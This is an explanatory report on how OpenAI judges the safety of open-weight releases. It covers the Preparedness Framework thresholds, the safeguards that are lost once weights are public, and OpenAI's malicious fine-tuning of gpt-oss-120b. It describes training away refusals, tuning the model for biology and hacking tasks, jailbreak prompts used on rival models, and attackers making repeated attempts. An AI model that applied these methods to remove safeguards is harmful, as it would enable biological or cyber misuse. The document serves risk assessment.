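# How AI companies with closed flagship models judge the safety of the models they release openly

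## Safety frameworks, thresholds and what changes when weights are public

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A fairly short program uses them to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download, run and modify that file. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API).

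Some companies release both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It has also published the weights of two smaller models under the name gpt-oss. Google has a family of open-weight models called Gemma, Microsoft has Phi and Nvidia has Nemotron.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose files are small enough to pass around. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gibibytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller has 20.9 billion parameters and needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. Someone who downloads it gets the result of that training for free and pays only for any changes they want to make.

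Companies keep their flagship models closed partly for commercial reasons. A company that charges for access to its best model would lose much of that business if anyone could host a copy. It loses less revenue by giving away a smaller model. On the main benchmarks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of the company's lighter closed models at the time, but stayed behind the stronger o3. Open models can also reach customers whom closed models serve badly. OpenAI mentions health work in places where privacy and cost are constraints, and developers who want to adapt a model to their own use. Companies also keep flagships closed to control what people do with them, and their safety policies address this second reason.

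### Test, compare, safeguard

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Usually, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with a threshold set in advance, and applies extra safeguards if the model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI may not deploy it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A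 model at Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to such harm and needs safeguards even during development.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes both professional virologists and people with no training. "Known" excludes inventing new pathogens, which falls under Critical. "Counterfactual" means that only help beyond what the person could have got anyway counts, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots existed.

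Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices make a weapon, because that would mean letting them try. OpenAI instead uses automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the real threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the equivalent of a model card for a closed product, shows how this works for a recent flagship. One test has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses that has gone wrong. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. On another test, about repairing published laboratory protocols, the threshold was 54% and Astra scored 41%. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for the High capability level, and the company decided to treat the model as High.

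That decision was a judgment, which OpenAI called precautionary. OpenAI thought that two of the passed tests might have become too easy to be informative, and added that laboratory studies with people could still change the conclusion. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes such studies, in which novices attempt harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. A company therefore infers from indirect evidence whether a model is above or below a threshold, and it can choose which conclusion to favor when the evidence is unclear.

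### What a closed model relies on

A closed model that reaches the High threshold can still be released if its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking inputs and outputs with classifiers, and searching for abuse afterwards. The last two work outside the model, so once the weights are public, a developer cannot enforce them on copies that other people run.

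| Safeguard | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines dangerous requests | Comes with the file, but further training can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Separate classifiers block dangerous questions and answers | Stay on the developer's servers; an honest user can add new ones, an attacker will not |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for misuse across conversations and accounts | Ends, because the developer no longer sees the conversations |
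| Account bans | The developer cuts off people who abuse the model | End, because running a copy requires no account |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer fixes a weakness or takes the model offline | Cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded |

Refusal training is the only safeguard that remains once a model's weights are public, and attackers can undo it. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further on chosen examples) to get past refusals or to optimise directly for harm, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

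One measure not listed in the table remains somewhat more effective once the weights are public. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Any resulting gap in the model's knowledge is still there after release, and an attacker has to fill it, which is presumably harder than unlocking something the model already knows. How much harder has to be tested, and it depends on what material the attacker can find.

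A case from the autumn of 2026 shows how much the safeguards around a model can matter. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outer biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, while variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the benchmark even without the classifiers. This is one benchmark and one early version, so it doesn't show that refusal training is generally worthless. But customers of the closed product would never have noticed the weakness, whereas anyone with the weights would have had the model without its filters from the first day. OpenAI could fix the weakness because it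 still controlled the model.

Refusals also distort measurements of what a model knows. One of the four biology tests for GPT-6 Astra has 60 questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, so a tester who looked only at the raw score would have underestimated the model's knowledge.

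An open model's behavior at release is only weak evidence about severe risk, which depends on what the model can do after a capable and hostile person has modified it. OpenAI accepts this in its framework. Its tests are meant to approximate what an adversary could extract, using a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it gives "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as an example of matching the test to the access people will have. Releasing the weights of an existing model can also require a new assessment. For gpt-oss, OpenAI trained internal versions of the larger model as an attacker might.

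OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a High model is safe from malicious users: they cannot get the dangerous ability out of it, monitoring will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. This has two consequences for open models that OpenAI does not spell out in the framework. First, publishing the weights for everyone rules out monitoring and trusted access, leaving only the first argument, which would have to hold against people who can retrain the model at leisure. Second, an open model in practice needs to be below the threshold, because it is hard to see how a company could make that argument today for a model that really has the ability.

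OpenAI regards any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of models, and it promises to reassess as techniques improve. If a reassessment is worrying, a company can add filters to a closed model or withdraw it, but it can do little more than issue a warning about a model whose weights are public. An open release therefore calls for a wider safety margin than a closed one with the same test score.

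### Absolute and marginal risk

Even after a careful test, a company must choose what to compare the result with. It can assess absolute risk, which is the harm a release could enable compared with a world without such models, or marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds to what already available models make possible.

In an invented example, 1,000 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. With the tools of 2021, 20 succeed, compared with 90 using the best open-weight model already available and 100 using the new model. The new model's absolute effect, measured against the 2021 tools, is 80 extra successes per thousand. Its marginal effect, measured against the existing open-weight model, is 10. If the company had set its danger threshold at 50 extra successes per thousand, the new model would be well above it on the absolute measure but well below it on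 the marginal one.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If the older model is freely available and cannot be recalled, withholding the new one prevents only the 10 additional successes, which is a real argument for releasing it. But these marginal effects add up. If four more releases each add another 10 successes, every developer can point to a marginal effect of 10, yet 140 novices now succeed and the absolute effect has grown to 120. A marginal argument also depends on how well the older models were measured and on which ones count as available. A closed model behind working filters arguably should not count as available.

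OpenAI's definition of High is absolute because it uses a fixed 2021 baseline, but OpenAI also allows for marginal reasoning. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it acknowledges the change publicly, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked an absolute question, whether attackers could bring the model up to High, and a marginal one, whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

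### The flagships cross the thresholds

In April 2025 much of this was still hypothetical. OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. As long as that was true, an open model was easy to defend because it was weaker than the flagship, which was itself below the threshold.

On 7 August 2025, two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had already done with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

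Then, in February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September it had designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together until it could run commands on the underlying computer. Before the designation, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the protections. It also limited early access for advanced security work to a small group of testers, which a developer cannot do when anyone can download the weights.

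The newest ratings date from 17 November 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting them in a review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that both new models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is also rated High in self-improvement. Other companies set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, uses Critical Capability Levels, and added a tier below them in an April 2026 update to its announcement.

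A model can be a good deal weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra and still be above the High threshold in biology, so being weaker than the flagship no longer shows that an open model is below it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one that did not cross High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, but this shortcut does not apply when the parent model has crossed High. None of this shows that any particular open model is dangerous.

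A company that wants to publish a model's weights can still deal with the threshold in two ways. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, ideally after modifying it as an attacker would, and publish enough for outsiders to judge the result. Or it can class the model as below the threshold by default, without such tests, because the model is small, its general benchmark scores are modest, or comparable models are already available. That classification may well be correct, and for a very small model it probably is, but it is an inference about a model that nobody has tested for the danger in question, and a mistake can't be undone after publication. For each open release, it therefore matters whether the company showed that the model was below the threshold or assumed it.

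## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then trained one copy for biology and another for cybersecurity. The biology copy improved on several tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. The cybersecurity copy barely improved. Overall, both scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold, though on some biology tests the gap was small or absent.

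Earlier reports on open models, such as those for Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead set out to measure the possible harm from a modified model.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for training models, can collect data in a harmful field and can spend millions of dollars on computing. The attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch; someone who could would have little use for the released model.

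Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is also a seven-figure sum, so money alone doesn't separate the two cases. The imagined attacker presumably lacks the expertise, and the budget for the experiments that come before a successful training run.

This attacker is far more capable than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High, but a skilled group could tune the model once and pass it on to novices who could never have done so themselves. "Uncensored" versions of many open models already circulate. Someone could also create dangerous abilities unintentionally, by training a model for legitimate science or security work that teaches it skills useful for an attack. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so their results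 help to estimate an upper bound on what novices could gain.

OpenAI's researchers did nearly all of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. They used the in-house system that trains OpenAI's own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. Because gpt-oss had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning before release, they expected gains in particular skills but no dramatic jump overall. They published only an outline of the procedure and kept the tuned weights private.

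OpenAI ran the experiment only on gpt-oss-120b, using a near-final version. The scores below may therefore differ slightly from those in the model card, which are for the released version.

### Removing the refusals

In the first stage, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and with slight adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An attacker who trains the model this way can therefore remove its refusals without making it less capable.

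The effect was largest on a test that required long answers about biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After the first stage of fine-tuning, it scored 62.5%, compared with an approximate expert baseline of 20%. Hardly any of the increase can come from new knowledge, because this stage rewarded the model for complying and included no biology training.

### Biology: the tests and the scores

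In the second stage, OpenAI trained the biology copy to search the web while it reasoned, because it had found in earlier work that browsing considerably raises scores on biological risk tests. It also trained the copy on public and in-house biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It added the protocol exercises after early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts on this skill.

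They then used four in-house tests:

- The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions whose answers people mostly learn by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, and has never published it. The most common answer among experts is right 80% of the time, while a single expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%.
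- The long-form test, also built with Gryphon Scientific, covers five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Another language model grades the answers against a detailed rubric.
- ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published laboratory protocols into which the test's makers have put a serious error. The model reads what went wrong in the laboratory and has to say how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI uses a higher figure of 54% as its threshold, which the paper describes as the 80th percentile and the model card as a consensus score.
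- TroubleshootingBench works in a similar way, but with 52 protocols that experts wrote down from their own laboratory work and that nobody can find online. Twelve experts took it, and the 80th percentile was 36.4%. OpenAI added a test of this kind after comments from outside reviewers, who included METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The table gives the scores in percent. The version of o3 had no refusals and could browse. The rival open models could not browse.

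| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | o3 | Best rival open model | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| Long-form | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
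| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement came from adding browsing and removing refusals, which took fewer resources than the biology training. On the tacit knowledge test, browsing added more than eight points and the biology training added 0.3. On the long-form test, removing refusals produced most of the gain, and the biology training added another 4.6 points.

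Scores on the two tests of protocol debugging hardly changed. The full treatment raised the score over the released model by 1.7 points on ProtocolQA, or about two questions out of 108, and by 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, or between one and two questions out of 52. The researchers had specifically tried to improve this skill, but the tuned model still scored about 26 points below the ProtocolQA threshold and 14 points below the median expert.

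OpenAI's conclusion about biology depends heavily on the protocol debugging result. Without it, little would separate the tuned model from experts. The model is far above the expert baseline on the long-form test, and on tacit knowledge it beats the 80th-percentile expert but falls short of the consensus answer. Targeted training failed to close the gap on debugging, which is decent evidence that an attacker couldn't close it quickly with similar methods. It is weaker evidence about an attacker with much more or much better debugging data.

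Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and lost to it on every other in-house test. Their chart, however, shows the tuned model at 75.7% and o3 at 76.9% on that test, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 higher. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. o3 clearly leads on debugging, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench.

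The tuned gpt-oss had the highest average score of the open models compared. Its simple mean across the four tests was about 50%, against 46% for DeepSeek R1-0528, 46% for Qwen3 Thinking and 44% for Kimi K2. OpenAI's closed o3 averaged 55%. Two of the three open rivals scored higher than gpt-oss on the long-form test, by margins that Wallace and colleagues consider noise, and Kimi K2 came within about a point of it on tacit knowledge. TroubleshootingBench was the only test on which gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin, and it did so even before the tuning. That test has 52 questions, so the statistical significance presumably depends on many repeated attempts, and a different set of protocols could change the result.

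The researchers also tested whether more computing time per question would help, by having many copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. This didn't raise the scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. Majority voting helps when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, so the result suggests that the remaining errors were mostly ones the model made repeatedly.

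### The SecureBio tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio on four tests that OpenAI had not designed. The first covers the knowledge needed to work with a selected group of human pathogens. The second has 200 questions on basic molecular biology methods. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers virology experiments that have gone wrong. It normally includes images, but gpt-oss can't process them, so all models answered a text-only selection of 101 questions. The average human expert scores 22% on the original version. The fourth, World-Class Biology, has 70 open questions that only a few specialists in the world could answer well.

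Wallace and colleagues found that the tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same score as o3 across the four tests, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. They used Perplexity Deep Research to represent DeepSeek with browsing. This commercial search product appears to run on a version of DeepSeek R1, so the comparison includes any changes Perplexity made. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included in this round.

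SecureBio's results are less reassuring than OpenAI's in-house ones. The tuned model fell short of o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, but the two were about level on SecureBio's question sets. SecureBio also tried longer tasks, such as biological design and getting past screening, and had experts probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI, the tuned model generally did better in this testing than an untuned DeepSeek R1-0528 but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". OpenAI published no scores for this qualitative judgment in the model card.

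Matching o3 also meant something different in August 2025 than it would for a new release, because tests of written knowledge have since become easy for the best closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that a later OpenAI flagship beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests and scored 68% on World-Class Biology. A future open model could also do very well on tests of written knowledge, and its developer would then need other evidence to argue that it is below the threshold.

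### Halving the biology data made little difference

OpenAI removed harmful documents from the training data, reusing a filter from its earlier model GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight.

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount. The two models do about equally well on general benchmarks such as GPQA, where OpenAI reports 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 81.4% for o4-mini. If the halving had made gpt-oss worse at biology, o4-mini should have scored higher on the biology tests once both models' refusals were removed, but it didn't. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict.

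Wallace and colleagues conclude that this kind of reduction is not an easy way to make a model safer. They also suggest that attackers may be unable to gain much by training gpt-oss on additional biology data. The first conclusion seems sound for a reduction of this size, because a model will usually still learn facts that appear in many documents when half of those documents are removed. However, it rests on a single pair of models that may differ in other ways. The suggestion about attackers is less well supported, because an attacker would want the documents that OpenAI had removed entirely, and the experiment didn't restore those. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that restoring them could raise the scores further.

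Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on the data filtering in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He had hoped that a good filter would sharply lower virology scores and saw no sign of that. He guessed that the filter did very little, but gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much data it removed or how sophisticated the filter was, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the filter's effect.

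### Cybersecurity: little to gain from tuning

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. These are staged hacking exercises in which the solver exploits a flawed program, breaks a code or takes software apart to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The training puzzles were from high-school and college competitions or had no difficulty rating. The researchers kept the professional puzzles for the final test and used Cybench, a public benchmark, to decide when to stop training.

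The model worked in a command-line environment with ordinary security tools and could browse the web. Since solutions to old competition puzzles are often online, the researchers blocked every site where they found one, along with any page containing the flag. They saw no cheating.

On the professional security puzzles, the fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the tuned copy scored three percentage points below o3, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. OpenAI had no human baseline, but its researchers expected a security professional could solve most of the puzzles.

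The second test used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. A typical task was to break into an online shop by combining several weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and a database that accepts hostile commands, and to move from machine to machine. The researchers expected a professional to solve all five. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they received hints, which implies some successes, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

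A score of zero is useful evidence here because a model that can't get through an easy simulated network lacks skills it would need to carry out a real attack on its own. Wallace and colleagues don't claim that a good score would show High capability, since the simulated networks are simpler than those of real companies. A zero also doesn't show how far a model is from its first success, or whether the tuned copy had come any closer than the original.

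The researchers give several reasons why tuning helped so little in cybersecurity. The biology copy had gained mainly from losing its refusals and from browsing, but the released model had never refused the cybersecurity test questions, and browsing didn't help much with them. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes in using its tools, ignored hints, and dropped promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks of this kind, so 264 hacking puzzles were unlikely to fix these habits.

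Besides using reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a predecessor of o3, both in their original wording and as rephrased by gpt-oss. OpenAI also had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and pick the best one. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

The cybersecurity result is fairly solid for gpt-oss as of August 2025, but it provides little evidence about newer models. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. gpt-oss lacked general ability at long tasks, and a newer open model could have much more of that ability before anyone tunes it for hacking.

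### How many attempts would be enough?

An attacker who runs a model on their own hardware can keep trying until something works. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked at pass@k, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and fitted this curve to the professional puzzles:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and (1 − *p*) to the power of *k* is the chance that all *k* fail. If α is below 1, the attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so each extra one helps less. At α = 0.5, 100 attempts have the same chance of success as 10 independent ones.

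In an appendix, OpenAI's researchers estimate from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75%. In a chart caption, however, they put the level of a human professional at 50% and write that reaching it would take hundreds of attempts. The number of attempts needed for 50% can be calculated from the curve's formula.

For a 50% chance of at least one success, the chance that every attempt fails has to drop to one half. For 75%, it has to drop to one quarter, which is one half times one half, so 75% takes twice as many independent attempts as 50%. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the 50% target needs half of the 367 attempts needed for 75%, or about 184. If α is 0.5, 367 attempts are worth about 19 independent ones, and the 50% target needs half of those, which takes about 92 actual attempts. The paper's curve therefore implies at most about 184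 attempts for 50%, not "hundreds", and probably fewer than 184, since the formula was chosen to allow for attempts that fail in similar ways.

Even the figure of 367 attempts is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call the method behind it naive. For the model card, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per puzzle. If the curve rests on a similar number, it extends far beyond the data. The formula also implies that the model will solve every puzzle given enough attempts. If it can't solve some of them, the true number is higher than 367, and the model may never reach 75%.

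Whether several hundred attempts are practical depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching open-source code for flaws, where failures go unnoticed. An attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system would probably attract attention long before then. Open weights make the code search easier, because the attacker pays only for computing and no provider sees the failed attempts.

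### Which way the design biases the results

Some of the choices in the experiment make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it could become. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, although earlier research had found that models do better with a setup that lets them keep track of a long task and hand parts of it to other copies of themselves. They also suggest that specialist software, or combining several models, could raise the scores. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking puzzles, for example, included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their main response to this concern is that the extra methods they tried in cybersecurity hardly helped. For biology, the only comparable check they report is majority voting. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low to moderate effort, meaning one without a dedicated research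 programme on how to get the most out of a model in biology.

OpenAI's comparison with rival open models makes gpt-oss look more advanced relative to them than it is. OpenAI gave its own model extra training, and in biology also a browser, but it didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. According to the online version of the model card, it instead used jailbreak prompts on these models, which are instructions designed to get around refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they are underestimating the other models and say that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. They argue that the bias is in a safe direction, because a rival that matches gpt-oss without the extra training is at least as capable.

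*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and measured their dangerous abilities before and after. The abilities rose substantially, and the increase was greater in larger models. Tuned versions of gpt-oss's large rivals would therefore probably have scored higher too. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. But it also implies that the available models were more dangerous, and the absolute risk therefore higher, than OpenAI's comparison suggests.

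OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss to maximise its ability in the third category of its framework, AI self-improvement. It tested the released version and a version without refusals. To rate High in this category, a model would have to be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss was far below this level and that a little more training wouldn't change that, since OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research tasks. In the model card, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 69.1% for o3. On a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, the gpt-oss models scored two points below o4-mini.

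Leaving self-improvement out of the fine-tuning tests could only have hidden risk, but the cybersecurity results suggest that it didn't hide much. In cybersecurity, as in self-improvement, the model's weaknesses were general ones in handling long tasks, and specialised training didn't remove them. Still, OpenAI has only a plausible argument about self-improvement, whereas it took measurements for the other two categories.

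Wallace and colleagues warn that some confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, especially in cybersecurity. (They label the intervals 95%, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would make them 90% intervals.) The 26-point gap on ProtocolQA is large enough to remain clear despite this random error. The claim that gpt-oss is no better than some other open model is less secure, because a real difference is easy to miss in noisy tests.

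Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and all of them are written. A commenter with laboratory experience replied to Greenblatt that growing a pathogen takes manual skills that are hard to put into words, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. Good written answers may therefore overstate how much a model would help a novice. Another commenter thought that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks and that it did worse on unfamiliar tests, which would also make the results overstate how much it would help. Greenblatt found this plausible but suspected that it applied to competing open models as well.

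The comparison with o3 can show that gpt-oss is below the High threshold only if o3 is below it too, and OpenAI used the same kind of indirect evidence to reach that verdict about o3. Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 35% chance that o3 would in hindsight count as High in this area, and about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would. The experiment measured fairly well how gpt-oss compares with o3 and with other open models, but much less well how any of them compares with the threshold, because nobody knows exactly which test scores correspond to meaningful help for a novice.

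Wallace and colleagues changed the conclusion in their abstract when *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* went to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the 2025 abstract, they wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference abstract, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The new conclusion concerns only marginal risk, though the findings before it are the same, including the comparison with o3. In the 2025 paper, they had warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases add up over a series of releases. They also expected that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new techniques, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model for certain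 tasks.

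## How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss, and who checked the reasoning

OpenAI said it could safely publish gpt-oss because malicious fine-tuning had not brought the larger model up to the High threshold, and because other companies' open models were already about as good at biology. OpenAI asked outside experts to check its testing method, but not the decision to release, and it did not tell them which scores would have counted as High.

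### From the announcement to the release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the project in March 2025, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. It would be the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Two months earlier, after the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the release as clearly a strategic response to this competition, although OpenAI presented it as giving users what they wanted.

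OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, already knowing it would have to apply the policy to an open model. In June it outlined extra safeguards because, it later said, its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The company had planned to release the open model in July, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025). It then postponed the release indefinitely, and heise reports that Altman said more safety tests were needed.

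OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, one of its closed models, and showed the early results to outside reviewers. In response to their comments, OpenAI added training data on protocol debugging, wrote a new debugging test whose answers were not online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It then published the gpt-oss weights on 5 August.

Under its framework, OpenAI leaves the assessment to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. Top management appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

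The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". OpenAI reported this conclusion in the model card without describing the group's discussion or any disagreement. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, but the public must rely on the model card and the research paper.

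So the final decision lay with Altman or a delegate, and Altman had publicly promised the model five months earlier, which created pressure to release it. But OpenAI missed its July date, which suggests it didn't treat the tests as a formality.

### What OpenAI would have to do for a High model

OpenAI has no separate rule for open weights. Its framework requires fine-tuning tests and a fresh assessment when OpenAI releases the weights of an existing model. The only other mention of releasing weights is in a list of access conditions that can vary between users. OpenAI could therefore give the weights of a model rated High to a few vetted partners and still argue that only trustworthy people had them.

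For a model that anyone can download, the only claim left is that attackers cannot extract the dangerous ability. OpenAI lists several measures that could support it: refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks, editing the model's internal activity while it runs, and removing dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data or making the model unlearn it. An attacker who runs the model can leave out the live editing, and OpenAI's own researchers had trained away nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. Removing dangerous knowledge is the only measure with much chance of surviving an attacker's changes, but filtering gpt-oss's training data had no clear effect on its biology scores.

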